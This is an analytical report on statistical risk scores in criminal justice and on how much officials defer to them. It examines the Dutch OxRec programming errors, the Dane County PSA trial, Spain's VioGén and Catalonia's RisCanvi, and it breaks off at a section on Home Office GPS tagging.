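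A bad ranking causes delay if staff eventually reach every alert, but it causes missed violations if the system closes everything below a certain rank. The prison and probation service's plans include both ordering and filtering alerts. It wants officials to receive information they can act on, but it also intends to "remove unnecessary notifications" and is exploring whether the monitoring service could enforce minor breaches itself. If it did, staff at Serco, or whoever holds the contract by then, would decide which breaches were minor, and a probation officer might never hear of them. The contractor would also find its deadlines easier to meet if fewer alerts required a report.

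The service has another idea for reducing alerts, which it calls e-surveillance: a system that would message wearers in near real time when they appear to have broken a condition, so that they can go home or charge the tag. This could remove many minor breaches without anyone having to judge them, and would warn wearers early about equipment problems. It could also wake people with false alerts, as Jeremey Johnson said the call centre did in Cook County. The service had paused work on the prototype and planned to resume it in June 2026.

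The auditors did not specify how a risk ranking should work. It could be a short list of rules, which staff could read and challenge, based on the type and length of the alert, the number of recent alerts and any known threat to a victim. A statistical model might perform better, but it would have to learn from past cases, and the records of those cases are poor. Not every breach pack has a recorded outcome, and the outcomes that are recorded show what an official did, which depends on how busy the office was and what the officer expected the court to do. A model trained on those records would learn to predict which breaches overworked staff had pursued. It might give a low rank to the major violations that probation officers already leave unexplored, because the records make them look unimportant.

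## The Netherlands: a faulty risk score in probation advice

The Dutch probation service used a faulty risk score for about seven years, and the officers who reviewed its results one case at a time had little chance of noticing. The score, OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism tool), estimates the chance that a suspect or convicted person will reoffend within one or two years. Officers calculated it more than 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024.

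The Dutch justice inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid) revealed the errors in *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, published in February 2026. The inspectors examined OxRec partly because critics had warned that it might discriminate. They compared the software's code, design documents and version history with the published formula and found three programming errors, all dating from 2018, when the probation service began using the score.

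### How OxRec calculates a risk

Seena Fazel and colleagues at the University of Oxford published OxRec in 2016. They derived it from the records of 37,100 people held in Swedish prisons in the 2000s, using Cox regression. This statistical method estimates how strongly each characteristic is associated with whether and how soon a person reoffends. The Dutch version has 13 predictors: sex, age, length of detention, a violent current offence, an earlier violent offence, marital status, education, employment, income, a neighbourhood score, alcohol misuse, drug misuse and mental health problems.

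Each answer has a weight. In the calculation for violent reoffending, for example, being a woman subtracts 1.364 and misusing drugs adds 0.4117. The software adds up the weights and converts the total, *L*, into a probability. The standard conversion for a Cox model is

risk = 1 − *S*^exp(*L*)

where *S* is the share of people with a total of zero who do not reoffend within the period, and exp(*L*) is the number *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *L*. A positive total raises the risk above the baseline and a negative total lowers it.

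As an invented example, suppose *S* is 0.90, so the baseline risk is 10%, and a person's weights add up to 0.5. The person's risk is then about 16%. If a programmer gets the sign wrong and the software uses −0.5, the result is about 6%. OxRec classes a risk of violent reoffending as low up to 10%, medium from 10% to 30% and high above that, so the mistake would move this person from medium to low. An officer who saw 6% would have no reason to doubt it, because many people do have a risk of 6%. The inspectors found no wrong sign in OxRec, but the errors they did find also produced believable numbers.

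Before the service adopted the score, the score's developers tested it on 15,401 Dutch people from 2011 and 2012. It greatly overestimated their risk, so the developers lowered everyone's result by a constant factor but kept the Swedish weights. The score was also worse at distinguishing people who reoffended from those who did not than it had been in Sweden. In random pairs of one person from each group, the person who reoffended had the higher score about 75% of the time in Sweden but only 68% of the time in the Netherlands, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

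### Three programming errors and two missing factors

OxRec has one formula for prisoners and another for everybody else, and the service's software swapped them. It therefore scored prisoners' risk of reoffending too low and other people's too high.

The software also wrongly grouped people detained for less than six months with those who had not been detained at all. The swap cancelled out this error, because it gave them the prisoners' formula, which was the right one for them. This makes repairs risky, because correcting only the swap would have given short-term prisoners a wrong score.

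The third error was the weight for drug misuse in the calculation for general reoffending, meaning any new offence. The software used 0.512 instead of 0.571, so the risk scores of people who misused drugs were too low.

Invented values for *S* can illustrate the size of these errors. Suppose *S* is 0.65 in the prisoners' formula and 0.70 in the other, and a prisoner's weights add up to 0.5. The correct risk of general reoffending is 51%, which is high because that category starts at 50%. With the formulas swapped, the risk is 44%, which is medium. With the right formula but the wrong drug weight in the total, it is 49%, which is also medium.

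The service had also left out two of the original factors. It left out migration background because using it would have discriminated directly by ethnicity. Instead, it gave everyone 30.75% of that factor's weight, matching the share of the Swedish prisoners who had such a background. It also left out severe mental illness, such as psychosis, for which the developers had no Dutch data. The software treated everybody as free of it, even when the officer knew otherwise, and so underestimated the risk for people who were ill. According to Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid, the service should have recalculated all the weights after removing a factor, because each weight depends on the others.

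The Swedish and Dutch definitions also differed for 11 of the 13 predictors. For example, the Swedish data counted a person as having a job if they did at least four hours of paid work a month, while Dutch officers also counted voluntary work and caring for children.

### What the 21% means

To measure the combined effect of the programming errors and the missing factors, the inspectors generated every possible combination of answers, more than 2.9 million. They calculated the risk for each one twice, once as the developers intended and once as the service's software calculated it.

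| Risk category from the service's software | General reoffending | Violent reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |

The probability itself was never exactly right. For general reoffending, it was too low in 75% of the combinations, by an average of 4.9 percentage points, and too high in the rest, by an average of 6.2 points. Some errors exceeded 15 points. The effect was smaller for violent reoffending because the two formulas differ less there.

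About 21% of possible answer combinations therefore received the wrong category for general reoffending. The share of people given the wrong category could be higher or lower, because the simulation counted rare combinations as heavily as common ones, and nobody has published that share. Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid's press release *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (2026) blurred this distinction by giving the figure as about a quarter and applying it to the service's advice.

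The direction of the errors is uncertain for the same reason. According to *Reclassering pauzeert gebruik algoritme na kritiek Inspectie J&V*, a report by the news agency ANP, the system often set the risk too low. But three of OxRec's four categories for length of detention cover people detained for six months or more, whose risk scores the swap lowered. If the simulation gave all four categories equal weight, these people made up three-quarters of it, which would explain why 75% of the results were too low. The real caseload includes suspects and convicted people who never went to prison. If they account for more than a quarter of it, as seems likely, the software overestimated risk more often than the table suggests. The public debate has mostly been about dangerous people whose risk was underestimated, but the main effect of the errors may have been to overstate the risk posed by ordinary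 suspects.

### From the score to the courtroom

Dutch probation officers advise prosecutors, courts and the prison service. They describe a person's circumstances, estimate the risk of reoffending and recommend conditions that could reduce it, such as treatment or an area ban, which a GPS tag can monitor. The Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's internal briefing *Beslisnota beleidsreactie rapport Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026) acknowledges that this advice influences whether a suspect is held before trial and whether a court imposes a particular sentence. Officers also used OxRec while supervising people.

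The officer first completed a structured questionnaire called RISC, which covers nine areas of life, including housing, money, relationships, addiction and attitude. At the end, the software automatically added the OxRec percentage and category to the report, then immediately prompted the officer for a final judgement of the risk. The officer could depart from the score but had to give reasons. Judges also saw the result, and the inspectors found references to OxRec in 97 published rulings, all concerning the risk of general reoffending.

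The service had sensible reasons for this arrangement. Officers often never find out whether someone they assessed reoffended, so they get little chance to learn from their mistakes, and a gut feeling about the person can sway them. The score was supposed to counter this by showing how often similar people had reoffended, and the officer was supposed to correct the score where it did not fit the individual.

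In practice the training weakened one of these checks. A podcast for officers told them that their own judgement was about as reliable as tossing a coin, and that they should not simply push OxRec aside. It also suggested that an officer who expected a medium risk when OxRec gave a low one could check whether the percentage was only a point or two below the medium category, and adjust their judgement accordingly. The software was not precise enough for this, since its average error was about five points.

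The inspectors interviewed five officers. Some said that OxRec counted as much as their own assessment, meant they had to think and justify less, and could settle a doubtful case. Others said that they still had to justify their view in full and could depart from the score. Researchers at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam found in 2021 that OxRec and criminal history had the most influence on officers' final judgement. For violent reoffending, OxRec had the most influence.

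Officers' judgement matched OxRec's category in 78% of real cases and differed in 22%. In a simulation, 21% of OxRec's categories were wrong. The similarity between the 22% and the 21% does not show that human review caught the errors, because one figure comes from real cases and the other from a simulation, and there is no evidence that officers departed from the score when it was wrong. The 78% does not prove automation bias either, because officers should often agree with a correct score, and nobody knows what they would have decided without seeing it.

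### Reviewing a case and testing a system

An officer reviewing one case can find wrong information about the person but not an error in the formula, because the person's file doesn't contain the correct result to compare against.

| Problem | What would reveal it |
|---|---|
| A wrong answer on the form | An officer comparing the form with the file |
| Severe mental illness missing from the score | An officer who knows the person's diagnosis and has been told that OxRec ignores it |
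| Swapped formulas or a wrong drug weight | Comparing the software's result with a separate calculation for a test case |
| Swedish weights that fit Dutch people badly | Comparing predictions with what many people later did |

The programming errors would have been easy to find. A tester could have entered two invented people with identical answers, one detained for a year and one never detained, and seen that the software's results did not match those calculated from the published formula. Officers don't have such a pair to compare because real people differ in many ways at once.

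The service had not set up enough software tests of this kind. Its test on Dutch data before 2018 checked how well the developers' formula predicted reoffending, not whether the service's programmers had copied it correctly. Publishing the formula didn't help much either, because researchers who read it couldn't see the service's software, and the officers who used the software every day couldn't see the weights inside it.

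Officers would not have discovered the errors through experience. Suppose an officer assesses 40 people whom the software gives a 40% risk, when the correct figure is 45%. On average, 18 of them will reoffend instead of the predicted 16, but the count commonly varies by three in either direction by chance. A conventional statistical test would need about 760 such people to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The service as a whole completes more assessments than that in a week, but it would have to wait two years to learn the outcomes.

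Even a large test can miss a swap if it measures only the average prediction. If the software scores prisoners five points too low and an equal number of other people five points too high, the errors cancel out and the average is right. The service would have had to check the two groups separately to detect the swap. It had no plans for any regular testing when the inspectors arrived.

Officers could have corrected only one flaw in OxRec itself, which is that its percentage is too low for people with severe mental illness. Officers often know when someone has a psychosis, and the training could have covered this flaw in one sentence. The inspectors concluded that officers did not learn enough about how OxRec worked to recognise when it was less reliable.

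The service also uses three simpler scores for men suspected or convicted of sexual offences: STATIC-99R, STABLE-2007 and ACUTE-2007. Each answer adds a whole number of points, and officers can see these points and check the total. The inspectors found no programming errors in how the software calculated the scores. But officers agreed with these scores even more often, in 82.1% of cases, although no one had tested two of the three on a Dutch population. The categories are also easy to misunderstand. "High" starts at a 19.6% chance of reoffending on STATIC-99R and at 50% for general reoffending on OxRec, and officers see no percentage for STATIC-99R.

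### Neighbourhood and income

A separate dispute, over whether OxRec discriminates, would have remained even if the software had been correct. In 2020 Gijs van Dijck, a Dutch law professor, argued that a neighbourhood score can stand in for ethnicity, because some neighbourhoods have many residents with a migration background. The minister replied that the score selected people by socio-economic status, not by race or origin. The inspectors noted that neither the minister nor the service explained why it could not select by both.

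The service also defended the neighbourhood score by saying that it changed the result by only 0 to 2 percentage points on average. But the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights regards neighbourhood and income as likely proxies for race or nationality, and accepts them only under strict conditions, including that they substantially improve the predictions. A factor that changes the result so little can hardly meet that condition. The service had never tested OxRec without the two factors, and Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid concluded that using them in this way was prohibited.

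The government has been more cautious, saying in answers to parliament published by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house, that the two factors might lead to indirect discrimination but could be justified under strict conditions. The service has promised to investigate. Here too an officer can do little, because the effect appears only when someone compares results across many people from different groups.

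### The pause

The inspectors told the service's directors about their first findings in July 2025. The service corrected the swapped formulas that autumn and stopped using OxRec on 12 February 2026, the day the findings became public, according to *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), a letter to parliament from the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid. The letter mentions other adjustments without listing them, so it is unclear whether short-term prisoners were briefly scored with the wrong formula after the swap was corrected.

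About seven months passed between the warning and the pause. At the usual rate, officers would have completed roughly 25,000 assessments in that time. In a written exchange, *Vragen van het lid Struijs* (Struijs and Van Bruggen, 2026), a member of parliament asked why the service had not stopped sooner. Van Bruggen, the state secretary for justice, answered that the pause affected many officers' daily work and that they needed new working arrangements to keep the advice reliable. This is a fair reason for not switching the score off immediately, but telling officers and judges that the percentages were unreliable would have required far less preparation.

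Officers still estimate the risk of reoffending, using the questionnaire and their professional judgement, with checks such as review by a second officer. A colleague may well notice weak reasoning or a missing fact, but two officers can also share the same gut feeling, which was the problem OxRec was meant to address. It is not known whether advice has become better or worse without the score. If the two formulas differ only in their baseline, swapping them did not change how prisoners ranked by risk, so even the faulty version may have contained useful information.

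Jessica Westerik, a director of the largest of the three probation organisations, called the findings "confronting and valuable", ANP reported. The service intends to bring OxRec back after checking all of its software and making the other improvements. It will also examine whether the EU's AI Act applies, as the inspectorate believes but the service had denied. Legal scholars, including Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues in *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?*, have also examined this question. The ministry expected to update parliament in autumn 2026.

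### Effects on individuals

Neither the inspectorate nor the ministry has identified anyone whose sentence, release or supervision changed because of the errors. The inspectors did not study how the scores affected advice or court decisions. Struijs asked how many serious violent offenders had been released early as a result. Van Bruggen replied that it was impossible to tell afterwards whether officers would have given different advice, let alone whether courts would have decided differently, because the advice always rested on human judgement, which nobody could reconstruct.

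She is right about any single case, because an officer who wrote "medium" in 2021 can't now say reliably what they would have written if the screen had shown "high". But the inspectors believed the service could have used the data it had collected since 2018 to recalculate OxRec's weights. If it still has people's answers, it can run them through the correct formulas and find out whose category was wrong. Some of those people may still be in prison or under conditions based on the advice, and an officer could reassess them.

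The service could also estimate how much the category influenced officers in general. People with faulty scores of 49% and 51% were probably very similar, but the software labelled the first group medium and the second high. If officers' own judgements differed sharply between the two groups, the label was probably the cause. This comparison would show whether the wrong categories were likely to have changed much of the advice, though not what a particular suspect's advice would have been.

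## Risk scores and official judgement: a Wisconsin trial and Spanish records

Dutch probation officers always saw the OxRec score before giving their final judgement, so nobody knows what they would have written without it. A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, avoided this problem by showing a judge the risk score in only about half of cases. On average, the score made almost no difference to the judge's decisions. Spanish police and prison staff reportedly keep their software's risk level about 95% of the time, which critics take as a sign that staff let the software decide.

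### The Dane County trial

In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), the set of risk scores that Cook County's courts also used before trial. The PSA comes with a recommendation that the judge is free to ignore. The study covered pretrial decisions at a first court hearing, not responses to tag alerts.

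A court employee numbered the cases in the order they arrived. Staff gave the judge a printout of the scores, the recommendation, and the age and criminal history behind them only in even-numbered cases. Prosecutors did not know which number was coming next, so they could not steer a case into either group. In every case the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and the lawyers sometimes added information about the person's work, family or record.

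The trial ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. The published analysis covers 1,891 people from the trial's first 12 months, each followed for a year. Most received a signature bond, which meant they signed a promise to return to court and paid nothing.

| | Judge did not see the PSA (943 people) | Judge saw the PSA (948 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 74.8% | 74.4% |
| Cash bail under $1,000 | 14.0% | 13.7% |
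| Cash bail of $1,000 or more | 11.2% | 11.9% |
| Missed a court date | 29.3% | 29.7% |
| New crime | 28.0% | 27.3% |
| New violent crime | 5.2% | 6.3% |

The difference in signature bonds is less than half a percentage point, with a margin of error of about four points. The trial therefore rules out a large average shift towards leniency or severity, but not a small one.

Opposite changes can also cancel out in an average. Imai and colleagues found hints that the printout made the judge more lenient with women and stricter with men whom the PSA rated as risky. Women received a signature bond 79% of the time without the printout and 84% with it, but the sample included only 400 women, so a gap of that size could easily be chance. The PSA had little effect on racial differences in the judge's decisions.

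The judge could also make release conditional on monitoring, but the analysis left such conditions out. This is a serious gap for anyone interested in tags, because a judge who saw a high score could have set the same bail as before and added a tag without changing the results in the table.

The analysis also covers only one judge, as *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) points out. That paper simulated additional judges to study how the design of such a trial can change the effect it measures. Learning is one plausible cause. A judge who reads the printout in every second case may learn which facts raise the score, then look for them in the other cases. Decisions in the two groups would then look alike even though the PSA had changed the judge's thinking.

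### Agreement without seeing the score

Ben-Michael and colleagues returned to the trial in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), which compares the judge's decisions with the PSA's recommendations. Staff calculated the PSA for every case, even when the judge never saw it, so the comparison is possible for both groups.

When the judge did not see the printout, 54.1% of cases ended in a signature bond that the PSA had also recommended, and 20.7% ended in a signature bond where the PSA had recommended cash bail. In the remaining 25.2%, the judge set cash bail, which may or may not have matched the recommendation. The judge therefore agreed with the unseen recommendation in between 54% and 79% of cases. When the judge did see it, the rate was 70%, according to a review of the field by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*. Much of that agreement would probably have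 occurred without the printout, so the 70% rate alone does not show substantial deference.

The judge may also have been right to ignore the rest. Ben-Michael and colleagues estimated that following the PSA mechanically would have imposed cash bail on more people who would not have reoffended. This estimate depends on statistical assumptions, because the trial had no group in which the PSA decided alone. A second randomised trial of the PSA, in Utah, should allow a firmer comparison. *Triage Score* (2026) recorded all the information that judges had when they decided, so it can better separate the effect of the score from that of everything else in the file.

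### Online participants and Virginia judges

Ben Green and Yiling Chen studied the same question in 2019 with online participants instead of judges. They showed an algorithm's risk score to some participants but not others and measured how well each group predicted reoffending. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that participants who saw the score predicted better than those who did not, but significantly worse than the algorithm. The score reduced false positives for both black and white defendants, but its effect differed by race when the defendant was high risk.

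In a similar experiment, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues found that participants changed their prediction in 7% of cases after seeing algorithmic advice. Some of their other predictions must already have matched the advice, so this figure is no easier to interpret than an override rate.

These participants had little reason to depart from the score. They worked from short descriptions containing only facts relevant to the prediction. A real official may have information the algorithm lacks, such as a threat made the night before, but also has to deal with irrelevant or misleading information. The experiments therefore show that people can underuse good advice, but they are weak evidence of whether a police officer will notice bad advice.

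Evidence from real sentencing comes from Virginia, which introduced a risk score in 2003, mainly to keep low-risk people out of prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges responded to the score. In an earlier working paper, they reported that people with higher scores received longer sentences and people with lower scores received shorter ones. But the incarceration rate did not detectably fall, public safety did not detectably improve, and judges appeared to use the scores less over time. Because the scores were not randomly assigned, other changes in sentencing could have affected these results.

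Age, marital status and employment all predicted when judges would depart from the recommendations towards leniency, while black defendants received longer sentences than expected from their scores. Some of these departures may serve legitimate aims, because a sentence also has to take account of blame and deterrence, which a reoffending score doesn't measure. The longer sentences for black defendants are much harder to justify. Stevenson and Doleac also simulated judges always following the recommendations, and found that there would have been less imprisonment and slightly more reoffending. The simulation assumes that people whom judges imprisoned would have behaved like released people with the same score, which is doubtful if judges had good reasons for imprisoning them.

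Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied 62 bail judges and found that a minority improved on the algorithm's recommendations by overriding them. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, these judges were more likely to detain people who were accused of violence against an adult or whose cases had aggravating circumstances. The less successful judges were more likely to detain people with an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of misconduct before trial. An agency that encouraged overrides in general would get more bad ones as well as more good ones.

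### VioGén and the 95% figure

Spanish police use the risk assessment software VioGén when a woman reports violence by a partner or former partner. It has run since 2007 everywhere in Spain except Catalonia and the Basque Country. In the 2019 version, an officer answers 35 yes-or-no questions about the violence, the man and the woman's circumstances. The software weights the answers and assigns one of five risk levels: not appreciated, low, medium, high or extreme.

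The level determines how much protection the police provide. At the lowest level, officers check on the woman discreetly from time to time. At the highest, they may guard her home or track the man's movements. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020) describes a case in Seville in which a high score led to the man wearing a tracking wristband. Police later saw the signal moving quickly towards the woman's home and broke in while he was trying to suffocate her.

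In other cases VioGén set the level too low. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024) describes the case of Lobna Hemid, who reported her husband to police in Madrid in 2022. The software rated her risk as low, the police accepted the rating, and she went home. Itziar P. was also rated low risk when she went to the police in Castellón in February 2018, although she had recordings of her husband's threats. Partly because of that rating, a judge refused her request to stop him from seeing their children, and seven months later he killed both children.

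Officers can raise the level if they think it is too low. Eticas' *Auditoría Externa de VioGén* (2022), an outside audit by an organisation that examines the social effects of algorithms, reports that officers keep the level in 95% of cases. Eticas took this figure, the most quoted about VioGén, from a 2014 study by Zurita Bayona because the interior ministry had not given it access to the data. At one point the audit misstates the figure as 95% of officers, which would mean that nearly all of them never changed a score.

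Officers are not allowed to lower the risk level, so the 95% includes every case in which an officer thought the level was too high, as well as those in which the officer agreed. The other 5% are all increases. The figure is therefore a poor measure of agreement, though it is relevant to the more dangerous error, which is leaving a woman with too little protection.

The figure is also out of date, because since March 2019 VioGén has calculated the risk of a lethal attack separately and can raise the overall risk level automatically. Juan José López Ossorio, a psychologist who has worked on VioGén from its early stages, told AlgorithmWatch that the number of high-risk cases almost doubled under the new form. Officers could have raised such cases by hand under the old form, but evidently they mostly did not. This is some evidence that they were correcting too little before 2019, unless the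 new calculation raises too many cases.

The interior ministry argues that trust in the software is reasonable. López-Ossorio told ABC News, an Australian broadcaster, that officers who have used the tool for a long time tend to trust it, and that it reduces the bias in their judgement. The tests partly support him. A 2017 study by his team found that a case with a new assault scored higher than a case without one between 66% and 80% of the time.

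VioGén did much worse with killings. A leaked judicial document showed that 14 of the 15 women killed in 2014 after reporting their attacker had one of the two lowest ratings. But about 94% of all active cases had those ratings in 2015, so assigning ratings at random in the same proportions would also have placed about 14 of the 15 there. With so few deaths, this comparison is rough. Antonio Pueyo, a psychologist who has advised VioGén since the beginning, argues that it should be judged on new assaults because killings are too rare to predict. That may be a reasonable way to judge the software, but officers are still responsible for noticing the signs of lethal danger that it misses.

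The government has since announced a significant overhaul of the system, now known as VioGén 2. *Spain overhauls ‘VioGén’ programme used to identify potential victims of domestic violence* (Spain in English, 2025) reports that this followed scrutiny of how well the system worked, including a New York Times investigation into how heavily police relied on it. A count from 2014 cannot show whether officers now depart from the score more often.

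### RisCanvi in Catalan prisons

Catalonia has used a different tool, RisCanvi, since 2009. It estimates the risk that a prisoner will reoffend, self-harm, be violent in prison or fail to return from leave. Prison staff interview each inmate about every six months and enter their findings. The short version has 10 questions and the full version has 43. The software rates the risk as low, medium or high, and about 100 staff called validators decide whether the rating fits the inmate.

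Jordi Camps, a senior official in the Catalan justice department, said that the validators' decision matched the software "in 95% of cases, if not more", according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*. Eticas' *Automating (In)Justice*, an audit that used interviews and public data, similarly reports changes to the software's result in fewer than 5% of cases. It concludes that RisCanvi runs with minimal human intervention and that staff often use it without fully understanding how it works.

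Camps anticipated this sort of criticism, saying that a low rating does not mean an inmate will get out and a high one does not prevent it. The 95% figure measures agreement about risk, not release, so officials could accept nearly every rating and still refuse leave to many low-risk prisoners. Staff also use their judgement before the software produces a rating, because interviewers decide how to answer questions about a person's attitudes and behaviour.

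Gemma Galdon Clavell, the head of Eticas, told Euronews (2024) that nobody measured how people handled the algorithm's suggestions. This is compatible with her organisation's figure, which counts how often staff change a rating but doesn't explain why they leave the others unchanged. Pueyo, who also helped to create RisCanvi, replied that the tool reduced errors in release decisions and helped different professionals work together.

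A high rate of agreement would be less worrying if the ratings were very accurate. According to a 2014 official report, the only public source on accuracy when AlgorithmWatch wrote, RisCanvi rated 77% of those who reoffended as medium or high risk (its sensitivity) and 57% of those who did not as low risk (its specificity). An outside researcher calculated from the same data that 82% of the people it flagged did not reoffend. By the formula from the first section, these figures imply that about 11 in 100 people reoffended. RisCanvi would have flagged about eight of those 11, along with 38 of the other 89.

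For the reasons given earlier, a medium rating for someone who stays out of trouble is not necessarily a mistake, and the department has since revised the tool to reduce false positives. But on those figures, nearly half of all inmates were rated above low, so validators had many elevated ratings to examine.

The department later commissioned an external audit, published as *Auditoria de l'algorisme RisCanvi* (Departament de Justícia, 2024). The department told Ara, a Catalan newspaper, that the audit had found "robust predictive capacity", comparable to similar tools abroad. The auditors also found that the short version missed the risk of self-harm more often among women, foreigners and people under 30. That part of the audit covered only the algorithm's results, not the procedures around them, so it can't show whether staff caught any of these errors.

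Carlos Castillo Ocaranza, a researcher who has studied RisCanvi, reports that it is about as accurate as human experts and tends to be more lenient. If so, experts working alone would rate many prisoners as more dangerous than RisCanvi does, yet validators almost never raise its ratings. This suggests that RisCanvi does influence the validators, and their deference to it may be helping some prisoners in Catalonia.

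### What the override rate hides

| Officials and score | How often they matched it | Matches without seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| Dane County judge, PSA | 70% | 54% to 79% |
| Dutch probation officers, OxRec | 78% | Unknown |
| Spanish police, VioGén | 95%, and they could only raise it | Unknown |
| Catalan validators, RisCanvi | 95% or more | Unknown |

The Spanish agreement rates look high beside the others. When the Dane County judge decided without seeing the PSA, the decisions differed from its recommendation in at least a fifth of cases, even though there were only two possible recommendations. Police officers choosing among five levels would be unlikely to agree with VioGén nearly every time if they judged independently. The comparison isn't exact, since a bail decision involves more than risk, but it makes it likely that VioGén has some influence on the officers.

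A score can, however, influence an officer without automation bias. The officer may keep the score because it is right, or because it already includes everything the officer knows. Changing it may also involve extra work. A VioGén officer who raises a case from low to medium commits colleagues to reassessing it every 30 days instead of every 60, and may have to explain the change. Some officers may disagree with a score but lack the time or nerve to change it, which is a different problem from not thinking about it at all.

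Staff can also disagree with the software without overriding its score. Suppose an officer thinks the software is likely to underestimate the danger to a woman. If it is unclear whether the man has shown extreme jealousy, the officer can answer yes to that question, and the risk level may rise. The record will then show that the officer accepted the score, although the officer's own judgement produced it.

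Even a count of genuine overrides is little help in judging their quality. In this invented example, three officers each review 1,000 scores, 50 of which are wrong.

| | Wrong scores changed, of 50 | Correct scores changed, of 950 | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer A | 50 | 0 | 5% |
| Officer B | 25 | 25 | 5% |
| Officer C | 2 | 48 | 5% |

Officer A is a perfect reviewer, and Officer C does about as well as someone changing scores at random. The Spanish figures are not enough to distinguish between them.

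### Modest effects or over-reliance

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions. They see no sign that judges rely too much on the scores, and think the decline in their use in Virginia should ease fears of automation bias. By contrast, Martínez Cristóbal, a Spanish legal scholar, argues that VioGén and RisCanvi have led professionals to set aside their own judgement.

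The review is right that judges often ignore scores. But its best evidence is a trial with one judge, which is weak support for its claim that the technology is far from transforming criminal justice. It also mentions Viljoen and colleagues' pooled analysis of 22 observational studies, in which risk scores were associated with lower odds of incarceration (odds ratio 0.63). Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call this reduction small, but if 40% of people would otherwise go to jail, it would lower that share to about 30%, which is not small. The better reason for caution is that more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias.

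The review's reassuring findings also apply mainly to American judges. It is not a systematic review, and it covers mostly English-language research on courts. A judge hears from two lawyers, and the side hurt by the score has a reason to challenge it. A Spanish officer filling in the VioGén form has no lawyers to challenge the score, and the woman reporting abuse may be too frightened to explain why it is wrong. Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* reports that only 35% of women knew their risk score, so most could not have disputed it.

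Martínez Cristóbal's conclusion is therefore plausible for the Spanish police, and the rise in high-risk cases after 2019 is some evidence for it. But a 95% agreement rate doesn't prove it, and nobody has published a comparison with what the same officers would decide without the software. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Green later criticised laws that depend on human oversight.

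### How to test for automation bias

A trial like the one in Dane County would measure how much VioGén influences the police. Hiding the score could leave a woman without protection she needs, but researchers could safely vary when officers see it. In a random half of cases, officers would record their own risk level before seeing the software's, and in the other half they would see the software's level first, as they do now. Every woman would receive the protection that goes with the higher of the two levels.

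Suppose officers agreed with the software 95% of the time when they saw its score before making their own judgement. If they also agreed 93% of the time when they judged first, the score would mostly match what they already thought. If they agreed only 70% of the time when they judged first, seeing the score would account for about 25 percentage points of the agreement.

This would still not show whether officers were accepting mistakes, since following a correct score is sensible. To find that out, researchers need cases in which they know the score is wrong. They could write training files in which a woman's statement describes a knife but the form records no weapon, and mix them with files that contain no error. They could then measure the share of wrong scores that officers change and the share of correct scores that they leave alone, and Officers A and C would get very different results.

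The errors should be ones a careful reader could find, like the missing knife. Failing to notice a wrong weight in the formula, as with OxRec, would not indicate automation bias.

The effect of paperwork is easier to test. The ministry could require some officers, chosen at random, to write a short reason whether they keep the level or change it, and leave the current rules in place for the rest. If overrides rose sharply in the first group, the extra effort of explaining a change had probably been discouraging them, though having to write a reason might also make officers think harder.

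Existing records might contain signs that officers adjusted their answers. In a version of the form that its developers described in 2017, a case moved from low to medium when its total passed 21.886. If officers were choosing answers to reach medium, unusually many cases would fall just above that line and unusually few just below it. A second officer could also complete the form from the same statement without knowing the first result. If the first officers' scores were consistently higher or consistently lower than the second officers', that would suggest the first officers were adjusting their answers to influence the score.

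The training files could also show whether workload affects officers' judgement. Eticas cites research suggesting that officers relied more on the automatic result when the pandemic increased their workload, but it had no data on how this affected women's protection. Researchers could give the same officers three files an hour on one day and ten on another. If the officers found the knife at the slower pace but missed it at the faster one, adding staff would probably help more than adding training.

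## The Home Office's GPS tagging of people on immigration bail

Unlike Spanish police, who start from a score generated by software, Home Office officials start from a legal duty to tag people who face deportation. They can leave the tag off for only two reasons, and are supposed to check every three months whether either now applies. In 2024, two courts found serious failures in how the Home Office had made and reviewed these decisions. It also uses software that recommends the outcome of a review.

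### The duty to tag

Immigration bail lets people whom the Home Office could detain live in the community under conditions. Landmark Chambers, a group of barristers, explains that the Immigration Act 2016 lets the Home Office tag anyone on immigration bail. The Home Office has a duty to tag those in England and Wales who face deportation, often because of a criminal conviction.

The two exceptions are that a tag would be impractical or would breach the person's human rights. The same exceptions govern removing a tag, as the Upper Tribunal set out in *R (on the application of Nelson) v Secretary of State* (2024). An official who thinks a tag has become pointless therefore can't remove it unless they also find that one of the exceptions applies.

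According to the National Audit Office, about 4,300 of the people recorded as tagged in March 2026, or 15%, were immigration cases. The Home Office orders these tags, and its own officials also judge suspected breaches and respond to breaches.

The tag records a location every minute, according to *PI submission on the GPS Tracking of Migrants in the UK* by Privacy International, a campaign group that opposes the scheme. At that rate, someone who wears a working tag for 18 months produces nearly 790,000 location points, which the Home Office calls trail data. The department's contractor holds the data, and officials can ask to see it.

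The Home Office introduced a hand-held alternative to the ankle tag in November 2022. Computer Weekly reports that people who carry the device have to submit biometric information several times a day. The charity report *Constantly on edge* (2023) called the technology relatively untested.

### The pilot for people arriving by irregular routes

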